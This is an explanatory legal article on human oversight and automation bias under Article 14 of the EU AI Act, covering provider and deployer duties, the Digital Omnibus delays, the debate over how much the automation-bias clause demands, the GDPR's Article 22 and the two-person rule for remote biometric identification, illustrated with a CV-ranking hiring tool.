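# Human oversight and automation bias under Article 14 of the EU AI Act

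## What Article 14 requires, of whom and from when

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, and the EU published the final text in July 2024. Article 14 requires companies to build "high-risk" AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are running. One clause concerns automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output. Another requires two people to confirm an identification before anyone acts on the output of a system that recognises people at a distance.

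Article 14 does not bind anyone yet. An amending law of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed its start to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. According to the law firm Cooley, the Act covers firms anywhere in the world if they put AI systems on the EU market or if people in the EU use what their systems produce.

### Which systems count as high-risk

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page describes four levels of risk. The highest covers nine banned practices, including social scoring. High-risk uses come next, then limited-risk ones, then everything else. The Commission considers most AI systems to pose limited or no risk, and Article 14 does not apply to them.

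An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways, and the European Commission's *Article 6* page gives the legal text for both. The first applies when the system is a product, or the safety component of a product, covered by an EU product safety law listed in the Act's Annex I, and that law also requires an outside assessment of the product before sale. The Commission's example is AI in robot-assisted surgery. The second is through Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes remote biometric identification, exam scoring, credit scoring and hiring.

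The company behind an Annex III system can argue that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only does preparatory work for a human assessment. The company must then document its reasoning and register the system. This exemption does not apply to any system that profiles people, which in EU law means evaluating someone through automated processing of their personal data.

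Hiring software is a useful running example because the European Commission has discussed it in some detail. The Commission's *Employment* page describes a tool that compares CVs with a job description or past hiring data, then produces scores, a "top 5" or labels such as "high fit" and "low fit". Although recruiters can review, override or add to the ranking, the Commission classes the tool as high-risk because its rankings and scores "serve as a primary input for decision-making". A program that only files information from CVs in a searchable database is not classed as high-risk.

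Suppose a retail chain receives 400 applications for a store manager's job. Software from an outside vendor scores each CV out of 100, and one recruiter decides whom to interview.

Under the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, as the law firm Arthur Cox reads them, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk. Human oversight is a requirement that high-risk systems must meet. The Commission also recognises that oversight can be ineffective. One of its hiring examples is a background-check tool whose risk scores largely determine which applicants advance, although a human review is formally part of the process. In another example, a ride-hailing platform has human oversight on paper, but the algorithm alone sets drivers' pay and appeals rarely change the outcome.

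### Providers and deployers

The Act divides the work between providers and deployers, which the annotated text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page defines. A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, whether for money or free. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. In the example, the software vendor is the provider and the retail chain is the deployer. If the chain had commissioned its own ranking tool and put it into service under its own name, it would be both.

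The recruiter is an overseer, not a provider or deployer. An overseer is a human being (a "natural person" in the Act) to whom the deployer assigns oversight. Article 14 gives her no duties of her own. It requires the provider to make her job possible, and Article 26 requires the deployer to assign a suitable person to it.

### Article 14(1) to (3): design for effective oversight

Under the main duty, in paragraph 1, providers must design and develop high-risk systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can effectively oversee them for as long as they are in use. The word "effectively" is important, but Article 14 does not say how to measure it. It sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch and does not require providers to run any test with real users. The full wording is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page.

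Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. These include risks from normal use and from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the provider's stated purpose that one could expect from ordinary human behaviour. Suppose the vendor's instructions tell the recruiter to read every CV and treat the score as advice. If she reads only the top five and rejects the other 395 unseen, she departs from the intended purpose in a way that is very easy to foresee. On that reading, a provider has to consider lazy or hurried use as well as careful use. Paragraph 2 places particular emphasis on risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems.

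Under paragraph 3 the measures must fit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context of use. They come in two types, and a provider may use either or both:

- The provider builds a measure into the system, where that is technically feasible, before placing it on the market. The vendor might hide each score until the recruiter has opened the CV.
- The provider identifies a measure that the deployer is to carry out. The vendor's instructions might tell the chain to have someone read a random sample of low-scoring CVs every week.

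A measure built into the system works the same way for every customer, instead of depending on how each one follows written instructions. Paragraph 3 requires measures to be proportionate but otherwise contains no general preference for building them in.

### Article 14(4): what overseers must be able to do

Paragraph 4 requires the provider to supply the system so that the people overseeing it can do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

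Under point (a), they must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and to monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. The recruiter would need to know, say, that the software learned from the chain's own past hiring and that it reads scanned documents badly. She would also need to know roughly what a normal spread of scores looks like, or she would have no way of noticing a day when every applicant with a foreign diploma scores below 30.

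Point (b) covers automation bias. Overseers must be able to stay aware that they may come to rely on the output automatically or too much, particularly when a system provides information or recommendations for a human decision, as a CV-ranking tool does. The vendor might place a warning beside the ranking, or explain in the manual how recruiters tend to favour candidates at the top of a list. Lawyers disagree about how much more than a warning the clause requires.

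Point (c) requires the vendor to enable the recruiter to interpret the system's output correctly, taking account of the tools available. A score of 82, for example, may measure only how closely the wording of a CV matches that of the job advert, and a recruiter could misread it as an 82 per cent chance of success in the job. A breakdown of what raised and lowered the score would be one way to help her interpret it.

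Under point (d), overseers must also be able, in any particular situation, to leave the system unused or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. The recruiter can invite the applicant ranked 212th, drop the one ranked third, or switch off the ranking for a job unlike any the software has handled before.

Under point (e), the overseer must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it, through a "stop" button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state. This applies to office software as well as factory machines. If the hiring software sends out rejection letters by itself, the recruiter needs a way to halt it partway through a batch, and a safe state is one in which the remaining applicants are still being considered.

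All five points describe what an overseer must be able to do, but the paragraph does not oblige her to do it. On a literal reading, a working override button satisfies point (d) even if nobody ever presses it.

### Article 26: what the deployer must add

Article 26(2) places a matching duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Act does not say what these four terms mean for a given job. For the retail chain, competence would presumably mean that the recruiter knows what a store manager does and could judge a CV without a score. Training would cover this particular tool and its known mistakes. Authority would mean she can depart from the ranking without asking permission, and support would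 surely include enough time to read CVs.

Article 26 also requires the chain to use the software according to the vendor's instructions, which makes measures that the vendor only wrote down there binding on the chain. The chain must monitor the system, and if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk, it must tell the vendor and the authorities and suspend its use. It must tell applicants that it uses such a system, and it must keep the system's automatic logs, as far as it controls them, for at least six months. Depending on what they record, the logs could be used to calculate the recruiter's override rate (the share of the software's outputs that she rejects or changes), but Article 26 does not require the chain to do this.

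Article 26(3) also leaves the chain free to organise its staff and resources when it carries out the vendor's oversight measures. This leaves something of a gap between the two sets of duties. The vendor can design a very good screen for reviewing CVs, but the chain decides whether the recruiter has two days or two hours for the 400 applications. The article's only limit on that decision is the word "necessary" in front of "support".

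The duty in Article 26(2) has also become more important since the Omnibus loosened the more general AI literacy duty in Article 4. Under the new text, providers and deployers must still support their staff's understanding of AI, but they need not guarantee any specific level of it in any individual. Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, points out that the stricter demands on people who oversee high-risk systems remain in place.

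Article 14(5) adds a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other biometric data with a reference database. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Some police, migration and border uses are exempt.

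### Commission errors and omission errors

Researchers were studying automation bias long before the AI Act, and it shows up in two kinds of mistake. A commission error is following a wrong output although other information contradicts it, as when a driver follows a satnav's instruction to turn left past a no-entry sign in plain view. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when someone sends a letter with "form" where it should say "from" because the spellchecker underlined nothing.

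The recruiter can make both errors. She makes the first when she invites the top-ranked applicant although his CV shows that he lacks a licence the job requires. She makes the second when the software, which normally marks CVs with inconsistent dates, fails to mark one and she lets it through without checking the dates herself. The two errors probably need different remedies. Showing her the evidence beside the score might help with the missing licence, but it will do little for a problem that nothing on the screen draws her attention to.

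Overseers can also overcorrect by rejecting correct outputs, though Article 14(4)(b) mentions only over-reliance. A recruiter who has learned to distrust the software and overrules it at random would avoid automation bias but would not be a useful check, so the number of overrides alone cannot show that oversight is working.

### The dates

The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (text on EUR-Lex), entered into force on 27 July 2026. Under it, the high-risk rules, including Articles 14 and 26, apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems, which are those in regulated products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. Lawmakers said they delayed the rules because technical standards and guidance were late and member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities. Standards bodies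 had by then missed two deadlines, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline.

If a provider placed a system on the market before the relevant date, the Act applies to it only once its design changes significantly. The lawmakers apply this exemption by type and model, so one unit lawfully on sale before the date is enough to exempt later units of the same design. Private employers could therefore keep using a CV-ranking tool first sold in 2026 after December 2027 without Article 14 ever applying to it, provided its design never changes significantly.

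Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This deadline seems to cover only systems already on the market, since it appears in the paragraph about them. A new system that a vendor first sells to a city council in 2028 would then have to comply from the start. Cooley, however, presents 2030 as a later deadline for all systems intended for public authorities.

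For regulated products, the Commission may limit the application of particular requirements, including Article 14, where product law already gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. The high-risk rules no longer apply directly to AI in machinery, and the Commission is to write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028.

### The open question

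The duties do not yet apply, so nobody has data on their effects. Evidence has to come from laboratory experiments and from workplaces where people already check machine output under other rules or no rules at all.

Companies preparing for the new rules are unsure what human oversight involves. In the opinion piece *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody says how to do it, how to enforce it or who the human should be. The last complaint is only partly fair, because Article 26(2) leaves the choice of person to the deployer, subject to conditions. The first complaint, about how to do it, is harder to answer. McClune also cites a report that several contractors who graded a chatbot's answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for having AI do the grading. This is a single anecdote about training models, not overseeing decisions, but a recruiter with 400 CVs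 to review in an afternoon could feel the same temptation.

By the end of that afternoon she will have signed off on a shortlist. The vendor may have given her an explanation of every score, a warning about automation bias and a working override button, and the chain may have sent her on a course. Her sign-off would look the same whether she had weighed the applications or just accepted the top five, so it is unclear whether duties about design can make it a real check.

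## Legal analysis of the automation-bias duty

Article 14(4)(b) determines whether the vendor has to do more than warn the recruiter. No court has interpreted the clause, because the duty does not apply yet. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) favour a demanding reading of it and show how hard that reading would be to enforce.

### The wording

The vendor must supply its software in such a way that overseers are "enabled" to do what the clause describes. The word applies to all five capabilities in paragraph 4. It requires the vendor to provide the means but not to ensure that overseers use them. A warning placed where recruiters never see it would presumably still fail this requirement.

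The recruiter must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Being aware of a bias is less demanding than resisting it, since she may know that she favours the top of the list and still favour it. But "remain" means that her awareness has to last. A paragraph in the manual may make her aware on the day she reads it in January, but the vendor must also enable her to be aware in October, at the 300th CV of the day. The view that the manual is enough is therefore hard to reconcile with the word "remain".

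Article 14 refers to the overseer's awareness of a "possible tendency", which is a general fact about people who work with such tools. The provider therefore does not have to detect whether she is over-relying at a given moment. Relying "automatically" means accepting the system's output without thinking, even if that output is correct. "Over-relying" means giving the output too much weight, which implies that some amount would be right, although the Act provides no measure of it.

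Both forms concern the system's output. This wording covers commission errors more clearly than omission errors. When the software fails to mark a CV with inconsistent dates, for example, the recruiter relies on the absence of a mark. A court could well treat a missing mark as an output, but the text leaves room for argument.

Because paragraph 4 applies "as appropriate and proportionate", the vendor can adjust its measures to the case. It will naturally cite these words to justify doing less, but for a tool that largely determines who gets an interview, they could equally justify doing more. Laux and Ruschemeier see a deeper difficulty in the Act's merging of two bodies of law. Product safety law works with a baseline of acceptable risk and treats harm as measurable, while fundamental rights law seeks the greatest possible protection of the individual. A safety engineer might accept that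 recruiters will approve two bad rejections in every hundred, while a rights lawyer would be concerned with the two applicants affected.

### How the clause came into the Act

Automation bias was already in the Commission's first draft of April 2021. Laux and Ruschemeier searched the legislative history for the reason and found very little. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, had asked in October 2020 for more effort against bias, but only in general terms. The European Parliament went further in an opinion, warning that people may trust an AI system more than their own judgement. It mentioned experiments that had shown the effect and added that a human in the loop is not a workable corrective in every case. To overcome automation bias, it called for safety by design and meaningful oversight with proper training. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front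 of the final law, no longer contain this explanation.

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It names only automation bias, though overseers are prone to others. Confirmation bias leads them to look for evidence that supports what they already think, and algorithm aversion leads them to trust a machine's opinion less than a person's, even when the machine is more accurate. The clause doesn't cover a recruiter who likes a candidate from her home town and then reads his CV for reasons to invite him, though her decision may be just as poor. Laux and Ruschemeier call the choice "somewhat arbitrary". They also point out that automation bias is not a legal concept, so lawyers have to take its meaning from psychological research, which goes back decades and is still changing.

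### A notice or a result

On the weak reading of the clause, a provider complies by telling overseers that automation bias exists, for instance in the instructions for use. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will do no more than this.

The case for the weak reading is stronger than it may look. Lawmakers could have demanded a result, since paragraph 2 gives oversight the aim of preventing or minimising risks and Parliament had spoken of overcoming automation bias, yet the clause itself says "remain aware". Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the mild wording may reflect the state of the science, because researchers have not settled the causes of automation bias or the remedies for it. Fairness to the vendor also supports the weak reading, because the vendor does not choose the recruiter, set her deadline or watch her work. It would be odd to punish one company for how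 another company's employee thinks, and a company facing a large fine should be able to know beforehand what the law requires of it.

On the strong reading, the vendor must take measures that actually reduce over-reliance, because paragraph 1 requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system. Paragraph 4 opens with the words "For the purpose of implementing paragraphs 1, 2 and 3", so the five capabilities it lists are meant to make oversight effective and do not replace that requirement. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the requirement of effective oversight becomes meaningless if nobody has to check whether an awareness measure works. If awareness alone proves insufficient, they would require proportionate measures against the bias itself, in line with current research.

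Article 9, on risk management, requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for the risks that remain, and provide information and, where appropriate, training. The amended text appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act. If over-reliance on a hiring system puts applicants' rights at risk, a vendor that addresses it only in the manual has skipped the first two steps. Article 9 also requires providers to test their systems before sale, against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, to ensure that they meet all the requirements in that part of the Act, including Article 14. The Act does not spell out that these tests need real users, but a vendor that has never tried its ranking screen on a recruiter would have little evidence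 to show an inspector that it complies with Article 14.

But Article 9 also limits the strong reading, because it covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information. The risk from a tired recruiter with 200 CVs left to review is therefore mostly the deployer's responsibility.

Under a middle position, the vendor might have to make sure that overseers actually become aware of the bias, without being responsible for whether awareness changes their decisions. This distinction matters only if people can know about the bias and still succumb to it, which experiments would have to test.

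The weak reading fits the clause better, but the strong reading fits the rest of Article 14. A court would probably impose a duty of effort, under which the vendor must choose measures supported by some evidence and test them, but need not guarantee that every recruiter resists automation bias. The words "appropriate and proportionate" would be consistent with that duty.

### Duties on the provider, causes at the deployer

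Psychologists trace automation bias to many factors. Laux and Ruschemeier list the user's tiredness and conscientiousness, training, accountability for the outcome, workload, task complexity, the social environment, interface design and the way the interface presents information. The vendor controls the interface, its presentation of information and the content of the instructions. The retail chain controls most of the rest, but Article 14(4)(b) binds only the vendor. Laux and Ruschemeier attribute this to the Act's origins in product safety law, which focuses on whoever puts the product on the market. Some proposals during the negotiations would have shifted more of the responsibility for oversight to users and deployers, but the final wording of Article 14 does not reflect them.

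Laux and Ruschemeier try to close the gap by interpretation. They argue that Article 26(2) should be read together with Article 14 to decide what competence, training and support are "necessary". In their view, if lawmakers thought automation bias important enough to name, deployers should also have to enable awareness of it, as far as they control its causes. They call this reading possible and plausible. It is sensible, but a deployer facing a fine would reply that Article 26 does not mention automation bias and that lawmakers could easily have added it.

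Proposals for reducing racial and gender bias in American courts suggest what a deployer could do. They include on-screen reminders, a slower pace of work, simpler tasks and a record of each person's decisions over time. Several of these would cost the chain money, and some would lower the risk of automation bias without making anyone more aware of it. On a literal reading of the clause, halving the recruiter's workload would not count, although it might help more than any warning. Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the Act for limiting itself to awareness.

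The amended Article 4 further reduces the deployer's obligations. The original article, which according to the European Parliament timeline applied from February 2025, required providers and deployers to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff. The Act's definition of AI literacy includes awareness of the risks of AI, which surely include automation bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, reduced this to a duty of support. Recital 8 explains that a strict duty did not suit every kind of company and burdened smaller ones in particular. In return, the Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which advises the Commission and the member states, must adopt recommendations.

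This weakens one reply to critics of human oversight, who object that overseers may know too little to challenge a system. In *Better together?*, an article on oversight and fairness, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) counted the literacy requirement among the Act's answers to that objection. They also criticised how the Act divides duties between providers and deployers, and its lack of rules on how organisations should arrange oversight. The reply now depends more on the training duty in Article 26(2).

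### Overcorrection

Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers will have an incentive to encourage overcorrection, because Article 14(4)(b) covers over-reliance on a system but not excessive distrust of it. A vendor that fears a fine could easily protect itself by making overseers doubt the software, for example by printing "this score may be wrong" beside every CV.

Suppose the software misjudges 20 of the 400 applicants. The warning leads the recruiter to catch ten more of these mistakes, but also to overrule 30 correct scores. Whether the warning is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. That harm falls on the chain and the applicants, while the vendor has its proof of compliance. A more ambitious vendor could study how overseers depart from its scores in both directions and design for the lowest expected harm from errors. Laux and Ruschemeier raise this possibility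 and note that it goes beyond what the clause requires.

They also offer a possible justification for the one-sided rule. Lawmakers may have accepted some wrong overrides to preserve human autonomy and keep decisions from drifting from people to machines. Corrêa and colleagues, though not replying to this argument, give a reason to doubt it. Earlier EU policy papers linked oversight to human autonomy, but Article 14(2) aims only to reduce risks. An applicant who loses an interview is harmed equally whether the recruiter trusted an inaccurate score or rejected an accurate one.

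### Proving a breach

Suppose the duties already applied and a rejected applicant complained that the recruiter had simply followed the software. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that automation bias, if it occurred, could itself be evidence that the vendor or the chain had failed to enable awareness of it. Showing that it occurred would be difficult.

Awareness is an inner state, but that alone doesn't prevent a court from establishing it, since criminal courts regularly establish intent. However, a single decision is weak evidence of automation bias, because the recruiter may have followed the score after reading the CV and agreeing with it. Psychologists usually demonstrate a bias through experiments involving many decisions, and re-enacting the chain's selection process as an experiment would probably cost too much and take too long. A standard test of a person's susceptibility to automation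 bias might help one day. The closest model is the Implicit Association Test, which aims to reveal unconscious bias, but psychologists still dispute how well it predicts behaviour.

That leaves expert witnesses, who could examine the conditions under which the recruiter worked, including what the vendor told her about automation bias, the technical documentation and the time-stamped logs. If the logs showed that she went through 400 CVs in 50 minutes, or 7.5 seconds each, an expert could reasonably doubt that she had assessed them. She might answer that she had discarded everyone without the required licence and spent her time on the 30 closest cases. The expert would still have to argue that her haste indicated automation bias.

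Judging whether an overseer showed automation bias requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from the researchers Langer, Baum and Schlicker. A vendor of hiring software sets its own fairness standard, under which the selection rate of each minority group should be at least 80 per cent of the rate of the most successful group. Ten women and ten men apply, and the software selects three women and four men. The women's selection rate is 30 per cent and the men's is 40 per cent, so the women's rate is only 75 per cent of the men's. The result is unfair by the vendor's standard, so an overseer who lets it stand seems to have trusted the software too much.

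She may, however, have looked at the figures and judged the selection fair. There were so few applicants that inviting a fourth woman would have raised the ratio from 0.75 to 1. She also does not have to adopt the vendor's standard. To protect fundamental rights, she has to consider EU non-discrimination law, in which courts have relied less on statistics than on context and their own judgement. The vendor, the chain and a court could each reach a different correct answer, and without an agreed answer it is very hard to say that the software led her to a wrong one. The problem is worse for AI systems that assist courts, another high-risk use, because only a further legal procedure can show whether a judgment was right.

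The weak reading avoids nearly all of this, because an inspector only has to look for the notice. This advantage may well decide which reading wins in practice. Authorities could make the strong reading workable by examining the vendor's preparation instead of the recruiter's state of mind. They could ask what evidence the vendor had for its measures and what its tests under Article 9 found, since it is much easier to prove that a test is missing than that a recruiter lacked a particular state of mind.

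Under Article 99(4), providers who fail to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, and deployers who breach Article 26, face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures. A vendor with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore pay up to €60 million, and one with a turnover of €10 million up to €300,000. Each member state decides how far it will fine its own public authorities.

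### A state-of-research clause

Laux and Ruschemeier propose to address the scientific uncertainty through harmonised standards, the European technical standards that give companies that follow them a presumption of conformity. The standard on human oversight should refer to current research on human-AI interaction, including all relevant biases. What counts as adequate would then change with the research, and providers would have to keep up. Ideally, the clause would bind deployers too.

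The most demanding form of this would be to test every oversight arrangement for automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier call such testing the "gold standard" but do not expect anyone to prescribe it, because of the cost. A cheaper form is a checklist of known causes and remedies, verified by psychologists. Laux and Ruschemeier admit that industry may capture the drafting of standards. A reference to research would also bring researchers' disputes into court, where judges would probably examine the experts' credentials closely and give more weight to experts from public institutions.

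Article 8 already obliges providers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, but only "on AI and AI-related technologies". Those words don't easily cover the psychology of the person overseeing the system, so the proposed clause would add to the existing duty. There is still time to adopt it, since by October 2026 only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, had come out and the others were still in development.

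### Leaving the high-risk class

The whole duty falls away, along with the deployer's duties, when the provider of an Annex III system claims the Article 6(3) exemption for systems without significant risk. The provider makes this assessment itself before the system goes on the market, and it needs to meet only one of four conditions:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by the job applied for.
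- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, such as the style of a finished letter.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without "proper human review". One example is a check for inconsistencies in a teacher's grading.
- It performs a preparatory task, such as indexing or searching files.

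The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would have providers interpret these conditions narrowly. A system that scores or ranks its input does more than a narrow procedural task, and one that produces a specific recommendation on a case does more than prepare the assessment. If several modules together influence a decision about a person, the provider must classify them as a single system, so it cannot avoid the high-risk classification by splitting a tool into parts. A CV-ranking tool would be high-risk regardless of these conditions, because it profiles the applicants.

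The European Commission disregards human involvement in classification because only the intended purpose counts. A tool for selecting applicants is still one no matter who signs the list. The type and degree of human involvement can help a provider show that a task is narrow, preparatory or only improves finished work, but the provider cannot obtain the exemption for a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement".

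Laux and Ruschemeier find a gap in the third condition. It depends on proper human review, which automation bias can undermine. Yet once the provider has claimed the exemption, Article 14(4)(b) no longer applies, and nobody has to make the reviewer aware of the bias. They would require providers to address Article 14(4)(b) in the self-assessment. The draft guidelines partly address this gap. Under them, proper review must be "meaningful and comprehensive", and the reviewer should weigh the system's result together with everything that went into the original assessment. The system should also explain the discrepancies it flags. The passage contains no reference to automation bias, and the provider judges for itself, before sale, whether reviewers it has never met will review results this way.

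In one example in the draft, a tool that looks for deviations from past hiring decisions loses the exemption if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, because it is then profiling them. Software used to detect over-reliance by scoring each recruiter's tendency to follow the ranking might well be high-risk for the same reason.

Authorities can re-examine how a provider classified a system, order the provider to comply, and fine it if it misclassified the system to get around the rules. The Omnibus kept the duty to register exempted systems in the EU database but reduced the information providers must enter.

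The European Commission missed the 2 February 2026 deadline that Article 6(5) set for the guidelines and published a draft on 19 May. A final version does not appear to have come out by early December 2026. The Commission acknowledges in the draft that even a final version will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

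The question of whether a person really decides is older than the AI Act. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law that provides safeguards, or based on explicit consent. The recitals give online recruitment without any human intervention as an example of such a decision.

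An employer can therefore try to escape Article 22 by placing a person at the end of the process. In their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions, data protection authorities warned that a company cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any real influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. Whoever oversees the decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and should consider all the relevant data. This test is stricter than Article 14(4) in one respect, because it depends on what the recruiter does as well as what she is able to do.

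The Court of Justice examined human review more closely in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case about the directive under which national police units automatically screen airline passengers' data. Officers must individually review every match before the unit passes it on. The Court noted that in 2018 and 2019 this review had shown at least five out of six flagged passengers to be false matches. It required member states to give the officers clear and precise rules with objective criteria, and required authorities to prefer the result of the human review to the automated one. It also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own assessment criteria without human intervention, partly because officers might be unable to find out why such a system had flagged someone. Article 14 contains no comparable instructions on how to carry out a review.

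The *SCHUFA* judgment (2023) concerned a German credit agency that calculated a score for how likely a person was to repay a loan. A bank refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score. The agency argued that it had only supplied a number and the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it, even if the bank had the formal power to decide otherwise. Corrêa and colleagues read both judgments as linking human intervention to the fairness of a decision.

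Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company can comply with Articles 14(4)(b) and 26(2) of the AI Act and still breach Article 22 of the GDPR. Even if the vendor provided every feature and warning and the employer trained the recruiter well, the decision may count as automated if the ranking in fact determines who gets an interview. In SCHUFA, the Court of Justice looked at the whole process of granting a loan, whereas the AI Act deals with what the provider and the deployer have each put in place. Proof is at least as difficult here, because an outsider can hardly ever establish that a person really made a given decision.

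The two laws also assign responsibility differently. The GDPR places it on the controller, the party that decides why and how personal data is processed. SCHUFA calculated its scores itself, but a vendor that only sells ranking software usually has no influence on how its customers process applicants' data. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore see no joint responsibility between provider and deployer unless a contract provides otherwise, so the retail chain alone would face a claim under Article 22.

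## The two-person rule for remote biometric identification

Article 14(5) requires two people to check a remote biometric identification before the deployer acts on it. The earlier paragraphs of Article 14 require only that people be able to check a system's output. Lawmakers can exempt police, migration, border control and asylum authorities from the two-person rule.

### Which systems the rule covers

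Paragraph 5 refers to point 1(a) of Annex III. The European Commission's *Recital 17* page defines the systems in that point by their function, whatever their technology or type of data, so voice recognition software counts as well as facial recognition software.

Point 1(a), as worded in *Annex I*, an extract from the Act published by the civil liberties group Statewatch, excludes biometric verification, whose only purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. Verification compares a face with one stored face, whereas identification compares it with a whole database. Suppose software wrongly matches two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons. Unlocking a phone takes one comparison, so a stranger would almost never get in. A search through 100,000 faces would produce one false match on average, even if the person in the picture is not in the database.

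The European Commission's *Biometrics* page gives examples of what does and doesn't count as remote biometric identification. If a fight breaks out at a football match and someone compares faces from the stadium's ceiling cameras with a database of offenders, the system counts. A camera at the entrance that picks out banned fans doesn't, because remote identification happens without people's active involvement and visitors step in front of this camera to get in. A fan whom the entrance camera mistakes for a banned person therefore gets no two-person check under the Act, even if it uses the same software and database.

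A police officer who compares a driver's fingerprint with the one on his identity card is also outside the rule. Software that follows a fleeing suspect from camera to camera by the colour of his clothes is outside it too, since it matches no biometric features. The rule does apply beyond public places, for example to a search for a burglar filmed on private property or a broadcaster's search of its archive for public figures. Annex III lists remote biometric identification systems only where other EU or national law permits their use, so a high-risk classification does not make a search legal.

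### What the deployer may not do

Under the European Commission's text of Article 14, the deployer may take "no action or decision" on the basis of the identification until two people have verified and confirmed it. Suppose the stadium's operating company searches footage of a fight, and the software matches a face to a season-ticket holder. On a plain reading, the company may not ban him, write to him, give his name to the police as a suspect or send a steward to his seat until two people have agreed that it is him. The company must still be free to look at more footage, because otherwise nobody could verify the match.

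The two-person rule applies to any action or decision based on a match, however minor. A steward who only keeps the matched person in view while others check the match is still acting on it. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

The rule also does not require anyone to look again at a face for which the software finds no match. In the terms used for automation bias, it guards against commission errors but not omission errors.

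The rule restricts the deployer, but its wording is about the provider. Paragraph 5 requires the oversight measures in paragraph 3, which the provider builds in or identifies for the deployer to carry out, to be "such as to ensure" that the deployer does not act before two people have confirmed the match. "Ensure" is stronger than "enabled", the word on which the weak reading of the automation-bias clause rests. The provider could build a lock into the software that shows reviewers only the two pictures and hides the name until both reviewers have logged in and confirmed the match, though a guard who has seen the picture could still approach the man in it. The provider could also put the two-person check in the instructions for use, which Article 26 obliges the stadium company to follow. It is doubtful whether an instruction alone can ensure anything, but paragraph 3 does allow measures that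 the deployer carries out.

Paragraph 5 contains no sentence addressed to the deployer, so if the vendor provides neither a lock nor an instruction, the deployer could argue that it broke no duty by acting on a single check. Recital 73, which explains the rule, is phrased more like a direct ban addressed to deployers, but recitals only help to interpret the Act and do not create duties.

### Who checks, and how separately

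The two reviewers must be "natural persons", so a company cannot replace one of them with a different AI system. They need "the necessary competence, training and authority", which Article 26(2) requires of all overseers, along with support. Competence should presumably include skill at comparing the faces of strangers, as well as knowing how to run the software. Authority should mean that a reviewer can reject a match even if her manager has already confirmed it.

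According to Recital 73 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 73*), the two people may come from one organisation or several, and one of them may be the person operating the system. The stadium company therefore needs only one person besides its control-room operator, and could share that person with a security firm. The rule should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and it may be enough for the system to log each person's check automatically.

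The word "separately" is harder to interpret. Two people who look at one screen together and agree aloud have probably not verified the match separately. The case is less clear when an operator confirms the match and her colleague then opens a file already marked "confirmed". On a lenient reading, these are two separate checks, because each person looked at the pictures and gave an answer. On a strict reading, neither may know the other's answer until both have given one. The strict reading fits the purpose of the rule better, since a colleague who already knows the first answer is likely to look for reasons to agree with it. The lenient reading fits the wording better, because the Act uses "separately" rather than "independently".

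Paragraph 5 also leaves open whether reviewers may see the software's confidence score, whether they need any evidence besides the two pictures, and what happens when they disagree. Technical standards could settle these points, and the draft standard on human oversight contains rules for reviewers.

The logs would not reveal much about how separate the checks were. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, systems of this kind must be able to record at least four things:

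- the start and end of each use
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

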